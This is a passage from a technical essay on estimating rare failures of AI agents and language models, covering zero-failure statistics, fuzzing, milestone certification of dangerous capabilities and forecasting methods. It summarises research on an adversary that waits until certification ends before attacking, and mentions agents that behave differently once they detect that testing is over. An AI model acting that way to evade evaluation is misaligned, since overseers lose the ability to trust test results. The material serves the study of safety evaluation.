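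Ordinary software also has unreliable tests, and Böhme separates two causes. Sometimes the outcome is random but its probability stays the same, which statistics can handle. Other times, an earlier test has changed something that affects a later one. His remedy for the second is to restore the program and everything around it to exactly the same state before each test. Testers can do this for an agent in an isolated environment by copying its files, inbox and memory, but they can't restore a live website.

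### Pairs of tests as an oracle

Many agents store facts from earlier conversations and look them up later. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) fuzzes this use of memory with a tool named U-Fuzz. Each test starts from a saved copy of the agent's memory and a question about it. U-Fuzz then changes either the question or the memory, and runs the original and changed versions from separate copies.

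The oracle uses the relation between the two runs. If the memory records that Emma lives in Chicago, rewording a question about where she lives shouldn't change the answer. Asking about Bob instead should produce Bob's address, and asking for something the memory doesn't contain should produce no answer. If a later message records that Emma has moved to Seattle, the agent should use the new city. After someone deletes the record, it should use neither city. Adding a fact about Bob's hobbies shouldn't change an answer about Emma. U-Fuzz fixes the expected result before it runs the test, so no model has to work out the right answer afterwards.

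Meng and colleagues compared U-Fuzz with four other ways of choosing tests. One mutated tests at random, and another kept only tests that reached memories not yet retrieved, much as a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code. In the remaining two, a language model chose the tests. The table gives the average number of distinct failures over three campaigns of 8,000 runs each, on four memory systems. Coverage is the share of stored memories that the agent retrieved at least once.

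| Memory system | Failures, random | Failures, coverage-guided | Failures, U-Fuzz | Coverage, coverage-guided | Coverage, U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 12.7 | 27.7 | 45.3 | 59% | 62% |
| A-Mem | 21.7 | 31.3 | 73.3 | 54% | 55% |
| Graphiti | 18.7 | 30.3 | 62.0 | 47% | 46% |
| MemOS | 15.0 | 30.0 | 53.7 | 65% | 67% |

The methods that used a language model to choose tests found between 22 and 36 failures. U-Fuzz reached about the same share of memories as the coverage-guided method but found 1.6 to 2.3 times as many failures, because it also keeps tests that retrieve already-reached memories in a new combination or order, and prioritizes rewordings that change the order a lot. High coverage is therefore weak evidence that an agent uses its memory correctly, since an agent can retrieve a fact for one wording of a question and miss it for another.

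This comparison is stronger than FLARE's because every method used the same initial tests, number of runs and oracle. But some of the failures may never affect a user. U-Fuzz counts a failure whenever the memory system ranks an outdated record above the current one, even though the model may still answer correctly after reading both. In a separate experiment, Meng and colleagues hid the retrieved records and judged only the final answers. U-Fuzz still found more failures than the two methods compared with it, but the results no longer showed whether the agent had retrieved the wrong memory or misread the right one.

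The approach works only when a tester knows how a change should affect the result. Knowing this is easy for stored facts and much harder for open-ended work. If a user rewords a request for a business plan, a different plan may be just as good.

Fuzzing transfers well to agents for finding faults and giving developers examples to repair, but the number of failures it finds is not a failure rate. *CART* (2026) applies a similar loop to safety tests of models and agents, using each result to guide the next test, and states that its results don't estimate failure rates in deployment. If a search finds sixty failures in one agent and thirty in another, this may mean only that the search suited the first agent better.

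### Whether anyone has estimated what remains

Nobody appears to have published a discovery estimate for the failures missed in testing an agent, though several studies come close. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) applies discovery estimators to 15 answers that one language model gave to the same question about oil producers. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a relative of the Good–Turing formula to estimate how much a model knows but hasn't yet expressed. Both concern what a model may say, not how an agent may fail. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates that the number of known failure types grows only logarithmically as failures accumulate, which would make a nearly complete catalogue realistic. But it acknowledges that existing catalogues give only final totals and don't show how quickly new types appeared.

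A developer could try the estimate on a random sample of 2,000 past requests, provided future requests resemble them. Suppose the agent fails in 12 ways, and six of these each occur only once. If all the successes count as one behaviour, the chance that the next request reveals a new kind of failure is about 6 ÷ 2,000, or 0.3%.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a different kind of failure. If merging similar cases leaves only two kinds that occurred once, the estimate falls to 0.1%. If reviewers treat every transcript as its own behaviour, no behaviour occurs twice and the estimate is 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows the same problem in data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing 14 activities into 78 finer situations, by sensor angle and movement intensity, raised the estimated share of use with too little data, although the data were the same.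 Testers of an agent would have to fix their categories before the test, as a laboratory fixes its failure criterion.

Agent runs are also expensive, so samples are small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error limit for the Good–Turing estimate that holds with 95% confidence however the behaviours are distributed. The limit is about 1.6 percentage points for 100,000 inputs, but for 2,000 it rises to about 11, which is far larger than the estimate of 0.3%. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case, but an owner who needs a guarantee can't rely on them.

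The closest work on agents instead estimates how many actions went unlogged. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses capture–recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals from repeated catches. Suppose one log of an agent's actions contains 80 entries and another contains 60, with 48 in both. The second log contains 48 of the first log's 80 actions, or 60%. If it also contains 60% of all actions, there were 100 in total. The two logs together contain 92, so eight appear in neither.

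Theodoro tested a more elaborate version on recorded agent sessions, replayed on a system that lost log entries when its components went down. Using two logs and a record of the final state of the agent's environment, the method produced a 95% interval that contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of problems with their records. Without the final-state record, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had removed entries from both logs. In a simulation where the logs lost slightly more of the actions that the final-state record couldn't show, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time. It was hardly any wider, so the error couldn't be detected from the result.

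An estimate of undiscovered failures could go wrong in the same way. If two teams fuzz the same agent, their findings would correspond to the two logs, and a large overlap would suggest that few failures remain. But if both teams use the same language model as the oracle, they will overlook the same failures, and their findings will overlap even if many failures remain.

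## What a test without failures shows

A developer whose agent has no failures in 3,000 runs has a censored result, like the inspector whose rod held 50 kilonewtons. The runs put an upper limit on the failure rate but don't show how far below that limit the rate lies. Engineers call this zero-failure testing and use it for parts that seldom fail or cost too much to test in quantity.

### The rule of three

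Suppose an agent fails on each run with probability p, independently of its other runs. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on an agent's failure rate after n runs without a failure is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 1 in 1,000. An agent with that failure rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses, but it would still pass all 3,000 runs about one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

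In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

A reliability figure from a test without failures means little without its confidence level. Benedict (1968), in *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, showed that five tests without a failure support a reliability of 99% at 5% confidence, or 50% at 97% confidence. Adding samples also raises the reliability figure less than people expect. Electronics Cooling's *statistics corner a failure to fail* (2025) describes 25 electronic components that went through 3,600 temperature cycles without growing tin whiskers, tiny crystals that can cause short circuits. This result showed a reliability of 92% at 90% confidence,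 and 150 samples without a failure would have raised it only to 98%.

The upper limit is a poor estimate of the failure rate itself. If every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the test, then by Benedict's calculation the chance of failure on the next run is 1 ÷ (n + 2). After 3,000 clean runs, that is about a third of the upper limit. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper limits chosen for caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommend using all the available information. For example, if one agent passes 300 runs and another passes 3,000, the first seems ten times as likely to fail when judged by the limits, although the only known difference is the amount of testing. But there may be little other information about a new agent, so the limit is still the safer number for deciding whether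 to release it.

### How an agent test breaks the assumptions

The rule assumes that the runs are independent, that they represent real use, and that the system doesn't change. Tests of agents can easily break all three assumptions.

A developer may reach 3,000 runs by repeating 100 tasks 30 times each. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the repeats add no information. The developer then has only 100 independent trials, and the limit is 3% instead of 0.1%.

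The tests may also leave out part of the agent's work. If they omit a kind of request that makes up 2% of real use, the clean runs provide no information about those requests. If the agent fails on all of them, its overall failure rate could be about 2.1%.

A developer who changes an agent's model, instructions or tools has a new system that needs new runs. An agent that stores memories also changes as people use it. An agent that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently once the test is over.

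Even when these assumptions hold, a developer can get a misleading result of zero failures by choosing which test to report. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) warns that choosing a system's settings after seeing the results can make it look more reliable than it is. Suppose a developer tests 14 versions of an agent, each of which fails on average once in 1,000 runs. The chance that at least one version passes 3,000 runs without a failure is 51%.

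Reviewers may also miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on medical side effects, advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked when a study reports none. If reviewers catch only half of an agent's failures, the upper limit on its failure rate after 3,000 runs with no failures found doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

### Certifying that an agent can't finish a task

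In tests of dangerous capabilities, the developer hopes the agent will not succeed, so a clean record is one with no successes. Agents rarely complete tasks such as setting up servers for themselves, so in 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided such tasks into milestones and started the agent several times from a prepared state before each milestone.

Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, asked what such a record implies about an agent that can keep trying. Their example was a task with four milestones, on which two early Gemini models had each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. They calculated how many attempts, each a single try at one milestone, an agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

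| Where a failed attempt sends the agent | Attempts covered by the same 40 clean runs |
|---|---|
| Back to the beginning | 169, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof |
| Back to a checkpoint halfway | At least 20 |
| Nowhere, because it keeps all its progress | 10 |

The paper gives the first and last rows, and the middle row follows from its general bound.

The first row uses the same reasoning as the rule of three. If the agent has the same chance p of passing each milestone, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − p)^40, which falls to 2.5% when p is 0.088. The chance of passing four milestones in a row is then 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. A run of four passes can end at any attempt from the fourth onwards, so the chance of finishing within B attempts is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006. This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

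An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes across all its attempts. If p is 0.088, its chance of finishing passes 1% at the 11th attempt, and it would almost certainly finish within 185 attempts. Many agents save their work to files as they go, so the last row may be closer to real use than the first.

The main theorem gives the smallest number of clean runs that can support such a claim when the permitted risk is very small and the number of attempts is large:

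clean runs needed ≈ ln(1 ÷ α) × (B^a ÷ (a! × ε))^(1 ÷ K)

Here α is the permitted chance of wrongly certifying the agent, ε is the permitted chance that it finishes the task, and B is the number of attempts. The checkpoints divide the task into segments, and the formula includes only those that the agent is still unlikely to complete within B attempts. The number of these segments is a, and the number of milestones in them is K. The most efficient tester divides nearly all the runs equally among those K milestones.

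For a task with four milestones, allowing ten times as many attempts requires 1.8 times as many clean runs if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning. The factor is 3.2 with a checkpoint halfway and 10 if the agent keeps all its progress. To certify a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, a tester would need about 1,200 clean runs if the agent starts over after each failure and 16 million if it keeps all its progress.

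Testing from prepared states can save a lot of work. At the same confidence, 40 clean runs of the whole task would show only that a single run succeeds at most 8.8% of the time. The 40 milestone runs lower that limit to about 0.006%, because it is the product of four small probabilities.

The multiplication is valid only if the agent's chance of passing each milestone in real use never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the test doesn't check it. If an agent occasionally finds a password that makes every milestone easy, it tends to pass them all in the same run, and multiplying the separate probabilities greatly understates the risk. The calculation also excludes shortcuts that skip a milestone. Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that milestone methods can underestimate how often agents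 complete whole tasks, which is a reason to treat the 0.006% as optimistic.

### An adversary that waits for the test to end

The transport assumption concerns unintended differences between the test and real use. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers an adversary who creates the difference deliberately. An evaluator watches the system until there is enough evidence to certify it, then stops watching and can't withdraw the certificate. The adversary can interfere with what the system reads, sees when the system is certified, and keeps this access afterwards.

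If the adversary does nothing until certification, the evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked system would have produced, so no statistical test can tell the two apart. Singh's main theorem states that this adversary can then cause an expected number of harmful events equal to v, the chance of harm per task under attack, times the expected number of tasks left after certification. A corollary covers a fixed period of unwatched use:

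expected extra harmful events ≥ H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

H is the number of unwatched tasks, p is the chance of harm per task without an attack, and γ is the largest permitted chance that the evaluator fails to certify an unattacked system. Suppose an attack causes harm in half of all tasks, an unattacked system never causes harm (p = 0), and the evaluator certifies at least 95% of unattacked systems (γ = 0.05). Over 1,000 unwatched tasks (H = 1,000), the adversary can cause at least 475 harmful events on average. Extending the test from 3,000 failure-free runs to three million wouldn't change this figure.

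Singh tried this on an agent doing simulated banking tasks. All 48 test histories led to certification. Singh then continued each one twice for four more tasks, once with an attack and once without. The attacked agent broke a security rule in 96 of 192 tasks. The unattacked agent broke none in 191 tasks, and its one remaining task timed out. If the timeout is counted as a violation, the attack caused 1.98 extra violations per four tasks. This shows how much harm a working attack can do after a clean test, but not how often real attackers would have the access it needs.

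An attacker may not know exactly when testing ends. In another experiment, a language model directed the attack with only unreliable hints about whether testing had ended. On average, it put the probability that testing had ended at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per eight tasks, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random. This difference is less certain, because it was no longer statistically clear when Singh counted every missing outcome against it.

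The theorem doesn't apply if the evaluator keeps watching the agent and can stop it. Singh also tested a monitor that shuts the agent down when violations become too frequent. Violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, even against an attacker who knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 unattacked deployments. Part of the drop in violations occurred because the agent completed only about half of its tasks before the monitor stopped it, but violations per completed task also fell, from 0.50 to 0.31.

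### Zeros in developers' reports

Singh also looked at how AI developers report such results, selecting one claim from each of seven developers' documents. Three of the claims gave a count. The last column below gives the exact formula's result for each of those three, because the rule of three is inaccurate for fewer than about 30 trials.

| Model | Reported successes | What counts as one trial | 95% upper limit |
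|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 0 of 10 | One run of a single task | 26% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 | One challenge, with 30 attempts | 53% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 | One challenge, with 5 to 30 attempts | 21% |

These limits treat the challenges as a random sample of some larger set of tasks, which they probably weren't. The limits also depend on whether the developer counts challenges or attempts. Claude failed 120 attempts in all, and if those attempts were independent, the limit for a single attempt would be about 2.5% instead of 53%. A reader therefore needs to know the unit as well as the count.

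The claims that Singh selected from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft did not include the number of trials behind each result. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for its model Phi-4-Mini. That could mean no defects in 50 trials, which allows a true rate of up to 6%. If Microsoft rounded to the nearest whole percentage, it could also mean 40 defects in 10,000 trials.

The audit doesn't show how common this omission is. Singh deliberately chose claims of zero or near-zero results, took only one per developer, and notes that a denominator missing from a claim may appear elsewhere in the developer's reports. For an eighth developer, Mistral, Singh found no suitable document.

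Stating the number of trials takes only a few words and lets readers calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on the misgrading rate is about 1 in 930 at 95% confidence.

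### When failures tell more

If neither of two systems fails a test, the test can't show which is safer. Reichherzer and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. They trained one version of the model on secure code. Neither the original nor the trained version typically failed in 2,000 runs, so those runs couldn't show whether the training had helped. A few hundred thousand runs produced enough failures to show that it had. A tester can use fewer runs by forecasting from conditions that make failure more common, but the result then depends on the forecast.

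A test to failure can also show how much stronger something is than it needs to be. Benedict calculated that showing 99.9% reliability at 70% confidence takes about 1,200 pass-or-fail tests of a single-use explosive device. If engineers instead measure a suitable quantity on each device and make an assumption about how it varies, about six tests may be enough.

Suppose six of the walkway rods all hold the service load of 40 kilonewtons. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is then 39%. Now suppose the tester loads the same six rods until they break, and they fail at an average of 50 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 1 kilonewton. The service load is ten standard deviations below that average, so if strength follows a normal distribution, almost no rod would fail in service.

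Benedict warned that such an assumption can be grossly misleading at the extremes, even when it fits a small sample. Suppose one rod in 500 has a hidden crack and breaks below 40 kilonewtons. A sample of six rods has a 99% chance of containing no cracked rods, so the calculation would miss the danger. Testing 3,000 rods at the service load would reveal about six cracked ones.

Testing an agent to failure can miss rare faults. Raising the rate of tool errors until an agent fails shows how many errors it can handle. But if the same agent deletes the wrong file in one task out of 500, for reasons unrelated to tool errors, that test may never reveal it. Running many ordinary tasks probably would. A developer with 3,000 runs could use 300 to find failure thresholds and the rest for ordinary tasks. If those 2,700 runs had no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 1 in 900, compared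 with 1 in 1,000 if all 3,000 runs were ordinary tasks and none failed.

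## Accelerated tests and forecasts of rare failures

Under ordinary conditions, it would take ten years to test whether a part lasts ten years. In accelerated life testing, engineers raise a stress such as temperature so that parts fail within weeks, then use a known law to calculate how long they would last in service. AI developers have a similar problem, because a model may answer billions of queries after release but only thousands in a test. Researchers have tried several ways to make rare failures show up sooner in testing, and the methods differ most in how they use the results to estimate failures in normal use.

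### From hours in an oven to years in service

The simplest way to speed up a test is to use the product more often. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (Thomas, 2015) repeats a textbook example of a toaster that a household uses twice a day for 20 years. A laboratory can run it 365 times a day and reach the same 14,600 uses in 40 days. The two are equivalent if failure depends only on the number of uses.

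Parts that age in storage need a different approach. Heat speeds up the chemical reactions that spoil a battery or corrode a circuit, and the Arrhenius law describes by how much. Engineers call the ratio of life in service to life in the test the acceleration factor. Notes from Auburn University derive it as

acceleration factor = exp[(E ÷ k) × (1 ÷ T_use − 1 ÷ T_test)]

Here E is the activation energy, the energy the reaction needs to start, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. The temperatures are in kelvin. Suppose a component with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts operates at 55°C (328.15 K) and the laboratory tests it at 125°C (398.15 K). E ÷ k is about 8,123, the difference between the two fractions is about 0.000536, and their product is 4.35. The acceleration factor is e^4.35, or about 78, so a component that lasts 1,000 hours in the oven should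 last about 78,000 hours in service, or nearly nine years.

The answer is sensitive to the activation energy. If the true value is 0.6 electronvolts, the factor is 42 and the component lasts less than five years. Escobar and Meeker (2007) review similar laws for other stresses, such as voltage.

### When heat changes the way a part fails

The law describes one failure mechanism, and the conversion is valid only if the same mechanism limits the part's life in service. Suppose a second mechanism, with an activation energy of 0.3 electronvolts, would destroy the part after three years of normal use. The oven speeds up this mechanism only 6.5 times, so it would take about 4,100 hours to cause a failure there. The first mechanism destroys the part after 1,000 hours in the oven, so the engineer predicts a service life of nearly nine years instead of three.

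Stress can also produce failures that never happen in service. Thomas describes a television transformer of which manufacturers had already made hundreds of thousands. An engineer tested it under extreme stress, found a new way for it to fail, and had it redesigned. No transformer of the old design ever failed that way in use. A stress expected to shorten a product's life can even lengthen it. ReliaWiki's *Arrhenius Relationship* gives the example of plasma-filled bulbs, which last longer when they are hot.

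For these reasons Thomas separates tests that rest on a known mechanism and law from highly accelerated life testing, or HALT. In HALT, engineers expose a few prototypes to extreme heat, cold and vibration, study what breaks, and strengthen it. This can make a product more reliable, but statisticians generally hold that it can't be used to estimate the product's reliability. Extrapolation becomes less trustworthy as test conditions get further from normal use.

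### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

In February, Broadwater (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. A shorter account, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), followed in April. The method, accelerated prompt stress testing (APST), gives a model the same prompt many times and counts how often the response is unsafe or incoherent. The main stress is a setting also called temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. At zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely word.

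Raising the temperature seemed to work as a stress in a trial run on one small model, Gemma 3N E4B, whose failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Broadwater then compared four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) on about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, with 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The April paper reports about 225 prompts for what appears to be the same design. Another language model judged the responses.

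The February paper reports how much the results at temperature 0 depend on the failure criterion:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful content, or no clear refusal of a harmful request | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Gemma looks 2.5 times as unreliable as GPT-OSS on the broadest definition and 11 times on the middle one.

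Broadwater argues that ordinary benchmarks hide these failures because they collect so few responses. With three responses per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 0.989. Collecting more responses makes the estimated failure rate more precise and reveals prompts that fail only occasionally, but it doesn't raise the average failure rate. Under the paper's scoring rule, Gemma's responses in the larger test would score about 0.88. Most of the gap between 0.88 and 0.978 must have some cause other than the number of responses.

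The method has no law for converting failure rates in the test into failure rates in deployment. To estimate failures in deployment, Broadwater multiplies the benchmark failure rate by the number of queries, so a rate of 19.5% becomes about 19,500 failures in 100,000 queries. This estimate holds only if users send the same mix of prompts as the benchmark, which consists largely of requests a model should refuse.

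Even with a law relating temperature to failure rate, raising the temperature wouldn't help much, since the highest setting in the trial run produced only 1.4 times as many failures as the lowest. Broadwater's April paper concludes that failures become more common as temperature rises, but the February paper's comparison, with equal numbers of trials at each setting, doesn't support this. Three of the models hardly changed, and GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8. APST is a reasonable way to measure how consistently a model handles a given prompt, but it does very little to accelerate failures.

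### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) leave the stress unchanged and extrapolate from a small number of queries to a large one. A single response either shows an unwanted behaviour or doesn't, so a test without failures gives little information about which queries came close. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to a fixed prompt shows the behaviour. Many queries that a model seems to refuse reliably have a small chance of producing the behaviour.

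The forecast takes five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and spreads out probabilities that would otherwise crowd together near zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Estimate the share S of all queries that would score at least as high, which is about 1 ÷ (m + 1) for the highest score, 2 ÷ (m + 1) for the next, and so on.
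4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to S = 1 ÷ n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. The score there is −(log n + b) ÷ a, and converting it back to a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict things like hundred-year floods. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which log S falls in a straight line at high scores, and call this the Gumbel-tail method. They expect this pattern by analogy with training, since a language model's loss falls predictably as developers spend more on training, and picking the riskiest of ever more queries is a little like training for longer. This analogy is much weaker support than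 chemistry gives the Arrhenius law, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

### A forecast worked through

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The ten highest scores run from about the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000. The fitted line passes through −2 at 1 in 100 and −1.5 at 1 in 1,000, so the score rises by 0.5 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries.

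| Number of queries | Score of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% |

If the developer had sampled each query only once, the ten riskiest would together have had about a 3% chance of producing at least one failure. The test would almost certainly have found no failures, and the rule of three would then have put the average failure rate below 0.3%. That result would not have revealed that one query in 100,000 elicits a failure about a fifth of the time.

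The same line gives a failure threshold, with the number of queries as the load. If failure means that some query works at least half the time, the threshold is a score of 0.37, which the line reaches at about 5.4 million queries. A developer who expects one million queries before the next version could report a strength of 5.4 times the service load. But the threshold is very sensitive to the slope. If the score rises by 0.6 per tenfold increase in queries instead of 0.5, the threshold is 1.3 million queries, and if it rises by 0.4, the threshold is 46 million. A factor of safety like the 1.5 used for aircraft would be far too small to cover an error of that size. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make.

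### How good the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries asking for help with each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured the probability that four models (two versions of Claude and their base models) would respond with one particular harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast this probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000.

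The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The errors are this large partly because the probability of one exact sentence can be tiny. An error of 0.1 in the score changes a probability near 19% by about three percentage points, but it changes one near two in a billion about sevenfold.

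Forecasts of larger probabilities were more accurate. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that signals useful instructions. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. A developer who assumed that the riskiest query in deployment would be no worse than the riskiest in the test would have been off by a factor of about three.

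Even when no single query is very risky, the total can be. Jones and colleagues also forecast this aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the aggregate risk is 63%. Forecasts of aggregate risk based on 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

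### Queries that the test didn't contain

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest building the test set from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to each model and that users find new uses for it. Their experiments split one pool of queries into test and deployment sets, so the results show that the method works for a larger number of queries, but not whether it works for different kinds of queries.

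A forecast can fail even when the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Suppose one query in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind. A random test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the test contains none, the forecast line describes only the ordinary queries.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) divides the forecast's error into three parts. The first is noise, which usually makes a forecast from the top ten scores too high. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that overestimates were more common than underestimates. The second is curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the highest scores climb faster than the line. The third comes from rare kinds of query that the test set lacks, and it also makes the forecast too low.

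Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tried, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low, which is the dangerous direction for an error. In one of the worse cases it was about 60 times too low, although the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set and both were random samples of the same prompts. This is the best evidence so far that developers shouldn't rely on the forecast's usual tendency to err on the high side.

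Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of forecasts on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and lowered the risk of a leak. However, the model might learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The score covered only the first token of each reply, so Schwarzer and Niekum checked whether a trained model leaked the password later in the reply. In 8,064 longer replies, the untrained model leaked it 388 times and the trained one never did.

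A developer could instead search directly for prompts that make the model fail. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, as the engineer did with the transformer. It can also miss common failures if it covers the wrong prompts, and, like fuzzing, it gives no failure rate.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for severe failures and estimate their probability. The method raises the severity in stages. To study excessively long responses, it generates random prompts and keeps, for example, the 10% with the longest responses. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, accepting only changes that keep the response above the length cutoff for that 10%, and repeats the process. If, after three such stages, 30% of responses exceed the length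 that counts as a failure, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%. An estimate took as few as 200 model responses, and the method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without access to their internals. However, the probabilities apply to prompts that a mathematical procedure assembled from tokens, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in deployment.

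### An unsafe copy and an exact conversion

Small elicitation probabilities take many samples to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely response, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when given 10,000 tries at each.

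To reduce the number of tries, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by adjusting its internal activity as it writes. The copy fails often, and they convert its failures back with importance sampling:

estimated failure rate = average of (1 if the response is a failure, otherwise 0) × (its probability under the real model ÷ its probability under the copy)

Suppose 50 of the copy's 500 responses are failures, and the copy was 1,000 times as likely as the real model to produce each one. The real model's estimated failure rate is then 50 ÷ 500 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 responses from the real model would contain no failures about 95% of the time.

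This is closer to accelerated life testing than APST is. It also has one advantage over accelerated life testing, because a developer can calculate both probabilities exactly from the models, while an engineer has to estimate the activation energy. Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

They also found that rewording a request, without any attempt at trickery, could greatly change its elicitation probability. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective of 25 rewordings raised the probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. One query's probability is therefore a poor guide to a whole topic. Their forecasts of the worst case among unseen queries were accurate, but the test was easy because the unseen set was only about twice as large as the set used to make the forecasts, and a random split put rewordings of the same requests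 in both sets.

The copy must still fail in the same ways as the real model. The same requirement applies to a method that takes less compute, described in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The method blends the real model with an unsafe one in varying proportions, measures the failure rate of each blend, and extends the trend to the real model alone. A commenter imagined an unsafe model that calls people "numbskull" and a real one that calls them "buffoon". Adding more of the unsafe model makes only "numbskull" more common, so the trend misses the insult that users would receive. Importance sampling has a milder version of this problem. Its estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every failure, but if the copy rarely produces "buffoon", most samples will miss it and most estimates will be too low.

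### Longer runs and real actions

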